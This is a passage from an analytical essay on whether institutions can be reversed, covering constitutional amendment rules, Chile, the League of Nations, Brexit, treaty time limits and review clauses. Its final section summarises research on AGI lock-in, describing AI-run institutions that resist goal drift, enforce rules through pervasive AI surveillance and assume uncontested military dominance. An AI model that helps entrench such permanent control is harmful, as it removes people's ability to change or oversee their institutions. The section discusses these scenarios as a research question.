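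The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions by 2006, more than any other country, yet its government was authoritarian for nearly all of that time. Old constitutions can also affect how new ones are applied. Mazzone and Tecimer show in *Interconstitutionalism* that judges regularly use a country's earlier constitution to interpret its current one, even after a revolution or civil war.

The figures for international organisations also need care, because 61 of the 218 deaths were cases in which a successor took over some or all of the work, and 40 were mergers. Excluding these lowers the share that died from 39 per cent to about 21 per cent. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) classed an organisation as major if it had a large membership, strong powers or at least fifty staff. On a stricter definition of death, 10 per cent of major organisations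 had died, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. A theory of increasing returns would predict this difference, since a large organisation costs more to replace and has more people to defend it. But successful organisations also attract members and staff, so their size may partly result from whatever kept them alive.

The counts therefore rule out the idea that institutions in general are nearly permanent, but they provide much less evidence about whether a particular rule survives when its institution ends.

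### How few Americans can block an amendment

Article V of the US Constitution requires three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50, to ratify an amendment, so any 13 states can block one. At the 2020 census, the 13 least populous states together had 14.6 million people, or 4.4 per cent of the population of the 50 states.

The true minimum is lower still, because each of those thirteen legislatures has two chambers and either can refuse. Bare majorities of voters in barely half of one chamber's districts can elect enough members to control it, and they make up about a quarter of the state. In principle, then, little more than 1 per cent of the country could stop an amendment that everyone else wanted. Thirty-four senators can also block an amendment earlier, in Congress. The seventeen smallest states elect that many and have 7.4 per cent of the population.

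These are lower limits, and the small states don't act as a bloc. In the 2024 presidential election, seven of the thirteen voted for Donald Trump and six for Kamala Harris. The practical obstacle is party. Each candidate carried more than thirteen states, so an amendment that either party firmly opposes will almost certainly fail. The rule doesn't always protect minorities, either. Because it counts states rather than people, the 38 smallest states, with 40 per cent of the population, could ratify an amendment proposed by Congress against the wishes of the other 60 per cent.

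Americans have used Article V to repeal an earlier amendment only once. The Eighteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in 1919, banned the making and sale of alcohol. The Twenty-first ended the ban in December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed it. Repeal had to meet the same formal threshold as the ban had in 1919, but the Depression had made the lost taxes on alcohol much more painful, and letting each state regulate or ban alcohol was an obvious alternative. Congress also sent the question to specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures, where the temperance movement had its strongest influence.

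The amendment rule may matter less than it appears to. *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) compares countries and finds that a country's habit of amending, which it calls amendment culture, predicts constitutional change better than the rule does. This finding fits poorly with the large effect that Elkins and colleagues attributed to amendment procedures in 2007. Habits and rules are hard to separate, though, because people who find amendment difficult may stop trying. The paper also questions the common claim that the US Constitution is the hardest in the world to amend.

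### Chile's constitution of 1980

General Augusto Pinochet's government wrote Chile's constitution to limit what an elected successor could do. When democracy returned in 1990, the outgoing regime's institutions had appointed nine of the Senate's 47 members. The centre-left coalition had won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but it needed 24 votes for a majority in the full Senate.

The electoral system protected the right as well. Each district elected two members, and a list took both seats only if it won twice as many votes as its nearest rival. With two main lists, one with just over a third of the vote in every district could hold half the seats. Amendments needed three fifths of each chamber, or two thirds for the most protected chapters, so the right could block any change it disliked.

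In 2005 the Chilean right agreed to a constitutional reform that it still had the legal power to veto. Under President Ricardo Lagos, Congress abolished the appointed Senate seats and the lifetime seats for former presidents, and restored the president's power to dismiss military commanders. The right probably agreed mainly because the appointed seats had stopped helping it. Elected presidents and other officials now had a say in filling them, and Eduardo Frei, a former centre-left president, held a seat for life. The right also kept the electoral system, which Congress did not replace until 2015.

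Mass protests over metro fares began in Santiago in October 2019 and spread to pensions, health care and Chile's constitution. The parties agreed to hold a vote on replacing the constitution, and in October 2020, 78 per cent of voters said yes. Voters then elected a convention of 155 members, which had to approve every clause by a two-thirds majority. The right won 37 seats, fewer than the 52 it needed to block a clause, and the convention wrote a strongly left-wing draft. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected it. In a second elected body, the right had enough members to outvote the left, and in December 2023 voters rejected that body's draft too, by 56 per cent to 44.

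Most voters can want a new constitution and still reject each one on offer. Suppose 40 per cent want a left-wing constitution, 35 per cent a right-wing one and 25 per cent the one they have. Three quarters favour a replacement, but if each side prefers the existing text to its opponents' draft, the left-wing draft loses 60 to 40 and the right-wing one 65 to 35. Real voters had other motives, including dislike of the convention and of the government of the day, so this is at best part of the explanation.

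On this reading, Pinochet's constitution survived because its opponents disagreed among themselves, and increasing returns had little to do with it. The text that survived was also very different from the original. Amendments over twenty-five years undid most of the restraints on elected governments that Pinochet's lawyers had put in, and in 2022 Congress lowered the threshold for further amendments to four sevenths. The two attempts to replace the constitution changed nothing directly. Elkins and colleagues noted in 2007 that it had been significantly amended, but in their data it would still count as a single constitution, continuously in force since it took effect.

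### From the League of Nations to the United Nations

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, had plainly failed, but failure alone doesn't explain why governments abolished it. They could have reformed it, as they have many disappointing organisations, and avoided the work of negotiating a new one.

Dijkstra and Debre give two reasons why governments did not keep the League of Nations in 1945. Governments wanted a fresh start, and the two most powerful had no attachment to the League. A peace organisation would have been worth little without both of them. The United States had never joined, because the Senate did not ratify the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet Union had joined, but the League expelled it in 1939 for invading Finland, and it was openly hostile from then on.

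The League's officials were in no position to resist. Its secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, had resigned in 1940, when enemy-held territory surrounded Geneva and many of the staff had left for Princeton, Montreal, London and Washington. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, which drew up the UN Charter, the League's representatives at first had no seats. A little later, the Pan American Sanitary Bureau was able to resist because its new director used the delay in setting up the World Health Organization to make the bureau too big to absorb.

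The League's last assembly voted on 18 April 1946 to end it, and its property passed to the UN on 1 August. Goodrich (1947) noticed in *From League of Nations to United Nations* that many people avoided mentioning the "essential continuity" between the two, for fear of turning opinion against the new body. Much of the League continued in the UN, which took over its buildings and archives, some of its capital and about 200 of its officials. A League report of 1939 became the model for the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the new world court's statute was closely based on the old one's. Like the League, the UN had a council with permanent seats for great powers, an assembly of all members and a secretariat.

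*From Covenant to Charter* (White, 2020) finds continuity in substance too. The League and the UN both left colonial empires in place at first, the League through its mandates and the UN through a trusteeship system that did not touch existing colonies. Enforcement changed much more. The League's Covenant relied mainly on obligations that its members accepted as equals, while the Charter let a Security Council dominated by the great powers impose sanctions. In return, smaller states expected protection from aggression. Governments thus replaced the part they blamed for the war and kept much of the rest, as the negotiators of the Rome treaty did a decade later with the Coal and Steel Community.

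Replacement is also attractive because it can change who has to consent. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that governments may found a successor when a few members are blocking reform of the original. Americans did this in 1787. Amending the Articles of Confederation, their first constitution, required the consent of all thirteen states, and Rhode Island did not even send delegates to the convention in Philadelphia. The convention announced that its new constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the states that ratified. If each state had independently had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to the same proposal, lowering the threshold from thirteen states to nine would have raised the chance of meeting it from about 25 per cent to over 99 per cent.

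Few institutions are as easy to escape as the Articles of Confederation, which nine states could leave behind by forming a working union among themselves. Nine members of the United Nations could not form a rival that the rest of the world would have to take seriously. A new body has to include the members whose cooperation makes it useful, and they may be the same ones who were blocking reform of the old body.

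### Brexit and the cost of leaving

In 1994 Pierson argued that the "constantly increasing costs" of leaving the European Community had made exit virtually unthinkable for its members. In June 2016 British voters chose to leave by 52 per cent to 48. Britain formally left on 31 January 2020, after 47 years of membership, and left the single market and customs union at the end of that year.

Pierson claimed that leaving the EU was becoming more expensive and that governments would therefore not do it. The first claim has held up well. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that productivity will be 4 per cent lower in the long run than if the country had stayed. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research estimated in 2023 that Brexit had already reduced output by 2 to 3 per cent. A 2025 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put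 the loss at 6 to 8 per cent. The range is wide because nobody can observe how Britain would have done had it stayed, and the pandemic and the energy crisis came at about the same time. A few economists who supported leaving had predicted a gain.

The British government expected to pay the EU a total of roughly 30 billion pounds to settle its past commitments, much less than 4 per cent of national output, which is more than 100 billion pounds every year. Most of the cost of leaving came from trade and investment that firms had built around membership, which is the kind of adaptation Pierson had in mind.

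Pierson's second claim failed because high costs deter a decision only if the people making it believe in those costs. Most members of Parliament wanted to stay, but they had handed the choice to voters in a referendum. Many voters doubted the forecast costs, and others thought control over laws and immigration was worth them. The law had also changed since he wrote. Article 50 of the EU treaty, in force since 2009, lets a member leave without anyone else's permission, although changing the treaty would have required all 28 governments to agree.

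Britain also had less to unwind than most members because it had kept its own currency and border checks. A country that uses the euro would have to create a new currency while savers tried to move their money abroad, and no such country has tried to leave. Brexit shows that a member could leave, but it is weak evidence about whether France or Italy could.

The exit was also incomplete. To avoid gaps in the law, Parliament copied existing EU rules into British law. In 2022 the government proposed that almost all of them should lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them. It abandoned this plan in May 2023, after businesses and lawyers warned that nobody knew exactly which laws would disappear. Madison had given Jefferson a similar warning about laws that expire together. Parliament instead revoked nearly 600 of the roughly 4,800 pieces of EU law that officials had found by then.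 About a thousand more had already been removed or changed, but most of the inherited law stayed as it was. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, because a customs border across the island would have endangered the 1998 peace settlement.

A country that leaves an institution undoes it only for itself. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organisation is more likely to die when a larger share of its members withdraws, but that organisations tend to survive the loss of a leading regional power, which often rejoins after reforms. The EU lost one of its 28 members, and no other has left since.

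### The conditions for reversal

Accounts of successful reversals tend to mention a crisis, a ready alternative, some compensation for the losers and a small number of veto players. The cases above fit this list only loosely.

| Case | Crisis? | Alternative ready? | Losers compensated? | Who could block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution, 1787–88 | Yes, a government unable to tax | Yes | Yes, equal votes in the Senate | Five states, where one could before |
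| Repeal of Prohibition, 1933 | Yes, the Depression | Yes, regulation by each state | Partly; states could stay dry | Thirteen states, but too few objected |
| League to UN, 1945–46 | Yes, a world war | Yes, the Charter | Partly; some staff kept jobs | The great powers, which wanted it |
| Chile's reforms, 2005 | No | Yes, a fully elected Senate | Partly; the right kept the electoral system | The right, which agreed |
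| Chile's drafts, 2022–23 | Yes, the protests of 2019 | Two drafts, neither widely accepted | Hardly | A majority of voters, who did |
| Brexit, 2016–20 | No single one | No | Hardly | Nobody outside Britain |

A crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient to undo a settled institution. Chile's right gave up the appointed senators in a calm year, while the upheaval of 2019 produced no new constitution. Institutions often survive crises in larger data sets too. Elkins and colleagues report that more than half of constitutions survive even major shocks such as wars and coups, and about two thirds of international organisations survived the First World War. A shock makes people willing to consider change, but they still have to agree on a replacement.

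Brexit is the only success in the table without a ready alternative. Voters had chosen to leave the European Union without choosing what would replace membership, and Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times in early 2019. Britain was able to leave only because Article 50 made departure automatic at the deadline unless every member government agreed to extend it. Under a normal amendment procedure, disagreement over the alternative would have kept Britain in, just as it kept Chile's constitution in force.

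Compensation matters most when the losers can veto the change. The small American states had a veto in 1787 and got equal votes in the Senate, while the 48 per cent of British voters who voted to stay in the European Union in 2016 had no veto and got very little. Reformers have had no success where a veto holder's loss is too large to compensate, as with permanent seats on the UN Security Council.

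The only thing all five successes share is that nobody who could stop the change still wanted to badly enough. This is close to a truism, but it explains why the number of veto players is, by itself, a poor guide to whether an institution can be undone. Prohibition, for example, was repealed even though any thirteen states could have blocked repeal. Six cases chosen for their fame can't show how often each condition matters; that would require a sample that includes attempts that failed early and were forgotten.

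## Whether time limits and review clauses keep options open

Governments give most of their treaties an end date. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty register, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Koremenos (2016) reports in *(Re)discovering the continent* that over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term. Governments must write such a term into the treaty, because international law otherwise presumes that the treaty lasts indefinitely.

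Koremenos thinks states put time limits in agreements mainly because they are uncertain who will gain in future, as the theory of rational design suggests. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she finds that states choose fixed terms more often when uncertainty is high and when they dislike risk, and less often when a fixed term is burdensome.

Suppose two countries each gain 10 units a year from a trade agreement. In five years a change in world prices will shift 15 units a year from one to the other, and neither knows which will lose. Under a permanent agreement, one will then get 25 and the other will lose 5. Each can still expect 10 on average, but a cautious government may refuse to sign, and the loser would have good reason to break the agreement. If the agreement ends after five years, they can negotiate a new one that gives each 10 again. The time limit is worth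 having unless the new talks cost too much.

To test the argument, Koremenos had one group of researchers judge how much uncertainty the parties to each agreement faced, and a separate group record its terms. An earlier version of the data, in *The Continent of International Law* (2009), covers 145 agreements. Uncertainty was high for 80 per cent of the economic agreements and 48 per cent of the environmental ones, and fixed terms were also more common in the economic agreements. The researchers often had to infer what governments were unsure about from the subject and the history of the period, so these judgments are less certain than the data on end dates.

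A fixed term doesn't show that anyone's options stayed open, since governments can renew an agreement unchanged. The best example of real change in Koremenos's *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota that also determined its votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares permanently, while African producers expected to expand. A limited term let both sides sign, and governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Brazil could not keep its old share by refusing to negotiate, because the agreement that guaranteed it was due to expire.

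Fixed terms may also make agreements quicker to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) finds that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Governments probably bargain harder over rules that will bind them for longer. But the subjects on which they want permanent rules may also be harder to settle, so adding an end date to a difficult treaty would not necessarily halve the negotiating time.

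Koremenos's data cover what governments wrote into their agreements at the start. They don't show how often terms changed as a result of a review clause, which requires or permits the parties to reconsider an agreement at a set date. Four well-known cases give some idea of when review clauses lead to different terms.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, an international organisation, owned the first global communications satellite system. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of western European countries founded it in August 1964 as an interim arrangement, set up for a limited time with a duty to negotiate its replacement. Members paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their expected use of them. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

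Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share of the votes as 60.1 per cent and its guaranteed minimum as 50.5 per cent. These figures are inconsistent, because new members could take up to 17 per cent of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. That would have reduced 60.1 per cent to 49.9 per cent, which is below the guaranteed minimum and not a majority.

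The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share as 61.0 per cent. With that figure, the shares of the nineteen listed members add up to exactly 100, and the American minimum is 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent. Forethought probably swapped two digits, and the United States did have a guaranteed majority.

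The United States could outvote everyone else on ordinary questions, although in practice the governing committee decided most matters unanimously. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European member had to agree. If the committee could not agree within sixty days on certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay the system at the start but not stop it.

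In return, the members agreed on a timetable for replacing these terms. The committee had to report on the options by 1 January 1969, and the American government had to call a conference within three months of the report. The new terms were meant to be in force by 1 January 1970, and had to protect existing investments and give every member a chance to contribute to general policy. But if the talks failed, the interim terms would stay in force until new ones replaced them, which favoured the United States. A member that disliked this could leave at three months' notice.

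Both sides expected America's technological lead to shrink and Europe's bargaining position to improve. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They got a promise of later talks instead, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

Washington accepted this trade because it was in a hurry. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was already ahead in communications satellites. The telephone company AT&T was also planning its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries. New transatlantic cables due by 1966 might have taken much of the business.

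The American government cared most about which kind of satellite the system would use. AT&T's system would have used satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve poor countries and remote military posts through simpler stations. Once Intelsat had built a geostationary system, nobody was likely to replace it with a medium-orbit one. The United States therefore had the most influence when the decision that was hardest to reverse came up, and gave up influence over decisions it cared about less.

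Intelsat's founders let the United States lead at first and promised to reconsider later. This is almost the reverse of the bargain Ikenberry describes in *After Victory*, in which a leading state accepts limits early so that the order it prefers will outlast its lead. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow stronger loses something by agreeing to terms that are hard to leave. That fits Europe's insistence in 1964 on new talks later.

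The American government began to make concessions before the conference. Its proposal of October 1967, in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*, would have limited any member to 50 per cent of the votes and required a two-thirds majority for all important decisions. It would also have kept a single manager with much the same role as Comsat. The conference opened in February 1969 and finished only in May 1971, after Japan and Australia had suggested a compromise.

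Under the final terms, no member could have more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. Comsat lost management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979. Members could also set up regional satellite systems more easily.

The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973, three years late. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) required acceptance by two thirds of the interim members, who together had to hold at least two thirds of the interim shares. No group could reach that share without the United States, so Washington could have refused the new terms and kept its majority.

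The United States probably gave way because refusing would have harmed it more than losing the votes. Intelsat's geostationary system was already in place, having achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Much of Intelsat's purpose had been to show that the United States could lead a cooperative venture, which would have been hard to do while breaking a promise to its partners. The partners could also leave, and by the 1970s they had a better chance of building an alternative. Forethought doesn't establish which of these reasons mattered most.

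The review changed who controlled Intelsat much more than it changed what Intelsat had built. The new members' committee took over the same satellites, and the promise to protect investments had ruled out starting again. Even so, the interim arrangement was a clear success, because the strongest member gave up a legally secure majority roughly as everyone had expected.

### The veto and the promised review of the UN Charter

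At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states objected to giving five countries a veto in the Security Council. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. He accepted a veto over the use of force, but proposed an amendment to remove it from attempts to settle disputes peacefully. The amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers had made clear that there would be no organisation without the veto. Tom Connally, an American senator and delegate, tore up his copy of the Charter while addressing the critics. He later recalled telling them that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but would also have to say they had torn up the Charter.

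The smaller states got a review clause instead. As adopted in 1945, Article 109 of the Charter allowed a conference to review the whole document if two thirds of the General Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council (nine since 1968) voted for one. If nobody called a conference within ten years, the question would automatically go on the Assembly's agenda, where a simple majority would be enough, again with any seven Council members. No permanent member could veto calling a conference, but any change it recommended would need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment, including those of all five permanent members.

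The critics could therefore force a discussion of the veto but not change it. They had the most bargaining power in 1945, when the great powers wanted their signatures. Once the critics had ratified the Charter, the five great powers could wait as long as they liked, since the existing rules would continue if a conference failed or never took place.

In November 1955 the General Assembly considered the question, decided that a conference should be held "at an appropriate time", and set up a committee of all UN members to recommend a date. The Soviet Union opposed any review, and other governments doubted that a conference could achieve much during the Cold War. The committee continued into the 1960s without proposing a date, and there has still been no conference. The paragraph about the tenth year remains in the Charter, although it has had no practical use since 1955.

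The one enlargement of the Security Council, from eleven members to fifteen, came through the ordinary amendment procedure. By December 1963, decolonisation had more than doubled the UN's membership from the original 51, and African and Asian governments wanted seats. The General Assembly approved the change by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. Among the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained.

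All five permanent members had nevertheless ratified the amendment by August 1965. The new states had become numerous enough that neither side in the Cold War wanted to offend them, and the enlargement left the veto intact. The new states therefore gained through their growing numbers a change they had not gained through the review clause, but it was one the permanent members could easily accept.

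### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, barred most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The American and Soviet governments at first wanted it to last indefinitely. The political scientist Michal Onderco writes in *Networked Nonproliferation* that America's European allies insisted on a time limit.

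West Germany worried that the treaty would hold back its industry, and Italy worried about the balance of power in Europe. The Italian delegate compared a permanent commitment to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for countries that gave six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving so easy. West Germany wanted a term of five to ten years, but the final text set it at 25, perhaps because the nuclear age was about 25 years old.

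At the end of that period, a conference would decide by a majority of the parties whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The treaty did not list immediate termination as an option, and lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the conference reached no decision. But a majority could have chosen to let the treaty expire after one further fixed period, and the nuclear powers had no veto. On paper, the non-nuclear states were in a much stronger position than the critics of the UN Charter had been.

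By 1995, the countries that had asked for the time limit no longer wanted to use it. Onderco attributes this partly to American military assistance and security guarantees, and partly to a growing view in Europe, especially Germany, that nuclear weapons were undesirable. The main opposition to indefinite extension now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Many of its members thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, and that having to renew the treaty would keep those powers under pressure.

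Some critics proposed extending the treaty for a series of fixed periods. In one version, each new period would need a vote in favour, while in another the treaty would continue unless a majority voted to stop it. Others wanted to attach conditions to an indefinite extension. The United States led the campaign for an indefinite extension without conditions. By early May, a majority of the parties, more than a hundred of roughly 178, had sponsored a Canadian proposal for this.

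On 11 May 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely without a formal vote. In exchange, they adopted stronger reviews every five years, a set of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty had required a decision on its extension after 25 years, but no comparable deadline enforced these promises. One of the goals was a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished negotiating one that year, but it has never come into force.

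Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, treats the NPT as a good fit for her theory. The parties did not know in 1968 how the treaty would affect them, so they tried it for 25 years and then made a better informed decision. By then, the European allies in particular had learned that the treaty did not ruin their industries or their security. On this view the time limit worked, because an option can be valuable even if nobody uses it.

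This view has a weakness, because the decision could be reopened only if the parties chose a further fixed period. The time limit kept the treaty's future open for 25 years, but the parties then extended the treaty indefinitely and gave up the chance to threaten non-renewal. A country can still withdraw at three months' notice if it believes extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. But withdrawing alone is very different from deciding by majority vote whether the whole treaty should continue.

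### West Germany's Basic Law

In July 1948 the American, British and French military governors told the leaders of the West German states to prepare a constitution. The leaders feared that a full constitution would deepen the division from the Soviet zone, so they insisted on calling the document a Basic Law and had the state parliaments approve it instead of holding a referendum. It took effect in May 1949, and its preamble described it as covering a transitional period.

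Article 146 provided that the Basic Law would expire on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect. The founders set no date for this and gave nobody a duty to draft the replacement. Article 23 provided another way to unify the country by letting other parts of Germany join under the existing Basic Law, as the Saarland did in 1957.

Both routes were open after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. East German civil rights groups and many politicians on the West German left wanted East and West Germans to write a constitution together. A committee of the Round Table, where East German opposition groups and the old ruling parties had been negotiating, completed a draft constitution for East Germany in April 1990. The newly elected East German parliament declined to take it up.

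The parties that favoured joining quickly had won the East German election in March. East Germany's economy was collapsing, thousands of people were moving west every week, and nobody knew how long the Soviet leadership would accept unification. On 23 August the East German parliament voted by 294 to 62, with 7 abstentions, to join under Article 23. Unification followed on 3 October.

In 1949, West Germany's founders imagined a future agreement among all Germans. They did not expect that West Germany would by then have a rich economy, a respected constitutional court and about four times East Germany's population, while the East German state was collapsing. Delay had strengthened the provisional arrangement. Forty-one years of laws, court decisions and treaties depended on the Basic Law, and joining under it also brought East Germany into the European Community without a separate accession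 treaty. This is a good example of path dependence in the narrow sense, because the Basic Law had become harder to replace the more it was used.

The unification treaty recommended that parliament consider further changes to the Basic Law within two years, including whether to put a constitution to a referendum. A 64-member commission began discussing this in 1992, but each of its recommendations needed a two-thirds majority. In 1994 parliament added a goal of environmental protection and made some other changes, but there was no referendum. Under a reworded Article 146, the Basic Law will still expire when the German people freely adopt a constitution.

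The provision for replacing the Basic Law had little effect on what happened at reunification. Extending the existing text was much faster than writing a new one, and West Germany, which held most of the power, already liked the text it had. Few Germans would call this outcome a failure, and the Basic Law has changed a great deal through ordinary amendment.

### Which feature mattered

The four cases differ in what the founders promised and in what would happen if no one agreed on new terms.

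| Case | What founders promised | Who gained from delay | If talks failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | Talks on a timetable | The United States at first, then Europe | Interim terms continued; members could leave | American share capped at 40%, Comsat lost management |
| UN Charter, 1945 | A vote on holding a conference | The permanent members | The Charter continued | No conference; a larger Council by ordinary amendment |
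| NPT, 1970 | A majority decision after 25 years | Supporters of a permanent treaty | Unclear | Indefinite extension |
| Basic Law, 1949 | Expiry once a new constitution took effect | West Germany | The Basic Law continued | Kept at unification |

None of these founders chose a simple automatic lapse, in which an institution ends on a set date unless its members renew it. The coffee agreements and the European Coal and Steel Community, with its fifty-year term, came closest. A lapse changes the bargaining because members who prefer the existing terms can no longer keep them by refusing to negotiate.

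Suppose cooperation between countries A and B is worth 100 units a year, and their first agreement gives 70 to A and 30 to B. Without any agreement, A could get 40 units alone. B could get only 10 at first but could get 40 ten years later, once it had developed its own technology. What B can obtain in year ten depends on the rules for ending the agreement:

- If the old terms continue and nobody can leave, A can refuse any change, and B still gets 30.
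- If the old terms continue but B can leave, B can credibly demand at least 40, since it could get that alone. A would rather keep 60 than lose the agreement and get 40.
- If the agreement lapses, both start from the 40 they could get alone. Splitting the remaining 20 equally gives them 50 each.

In this example, B gains much more from the growth of its alternatives than from the lapse by itself. If B could still get only 10 alone in year ten, a right to leave would gain it nothing, because it already gets 30. A lapse would leave A and B dividing the 50 units beyond what they could get alone, so A would get 65 and B 35.

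Intelsat resembles the agreement that B can leave. Its interim terms did not lapse, and the American government could legally have kept them, but its partners could withdraw with three months' notice, and they grew stronger, as they had expected. The coffee agreements are closer to the agreement that lapses. African producers had more coffee to sell each time the quotas were renegotiated, and Brazil's share fell.

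In the other cases, power or preferences shifted against those who wanted new terms. The UN's smaller members gained votes but could not overcome the veto, and leaving would have hurt them more than it hurt the permanent members. West Germany became far stronger than East Germany. The European governments that had demanded a time limit for the NPT no longer had a reason to want one, and the remaining critics lacked a majority.

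The duty to negotiate mattered less than this, though it was probably necessary at Intelsat. A named government had to call a conference by a known date, so the Europeans did not have to use their new bargaining power to get talks started. Article 109 of the UN Charter guaranteed only a vote on whether to hold a conference, and governments agreed to one in principle but never set a date. Even when a duty to negotiate ensures that governments discuss the terms, they may well decide to keep them. The NPT conference took place on schedule and made the treaty permanent.

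An expected shift in bargaining power therefore seems to be the most important of the three features, provided the shift happens and favours those who want change. Founders can't write such a shift into an agreement, and they may misjudge its direction, as the Germans did in 1949. But they can choose what happens if talks fail, which determines how much a shift matters. The four cases don't prove this, since Intelsat had several advantages at once and nobody can say which was enough. Koremenos's sample could provide a better test if researchers recorded, for every agreement that reached its review date, what would have happened without a new deal and whether the terms then changed.

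An automatic lapse also risks serious losses. In the example, A and B together lose 20 units a year if the agreement ends and they fail to replace it. The loss would be far larger for an institution that its members could not easily rebuild. If the UN Charter had been due to lapse in 1955, the smaller states would have had a real chance to bargain over the veto, but they would have been relying on the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on a new Charter during the Cold War.

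## Whether advanced AI could make early institutions permanent

The US Constitution and the UN Charter depend on people to interpret and enforce them, and those people die, disagree and change their minds. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that future institutions might not depend on people in this way. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

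A feature of the world can be called locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are plausible afterwards. The world can still keep changing after a lock-in. Human extinction would count, and so would groups of space settlers moving too far apart for anyone to coordinate them again.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the term "lock-in" for features that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that whether a change is possible depends on whose options one considers, since an AI built to dislike a change might be able to make it anyway. They concede that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's values from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

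### How an AI-run institution could last

A written constitution records little of what its drafters thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. Founders with AGI could store a mind alongside the text for later generations to consult. That mind might be an AI system that had discussed with them at length how the rules apply to awkward cases or, if it becomes possible, a digital emulation of a founder's brain.

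Storing several copies would protect that mind from decay. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the computer accepts the value that most copies show. With three copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 3,400, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the institution would have to spread its copies around the world.

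An AI system that acts in the world also has to learn, and learning might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest keeping the original system unchanged and running fresh copies of it to judge important cases. The institution could present the same case to several copies, with the arguments in different orders, and treat disagreement as a warning. It could also reset its working systems often and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. If some argument kept changing the systems' goals, a cautious enough institution could prevent them from encountering that argument, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

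The institution must also enforce its rules. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders, but loyal AI systems could do the same work. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a separate AI watching each person to show that even extreme surveillance would be affordable. In 2022 it cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain, and the price has tended to fall. They think much lighter control, mainly over weapons and unauthorised space travel, would probably be enough. But here they assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

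### What is feasible and what is likely

Nearly all of these claims are about what someone could build. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and defending the institution are solid. They are less sure about preventing drift and about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. The probability that anyone will create such a society must be lower.

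Finnveden and colleagues say much less about that chance. Perhaps almost nobody wants an institution that they could not later change themselves. But some dictators have wanted lasting influence, and many people might support a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. They also argue that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over a thousand years is 63 per cent.

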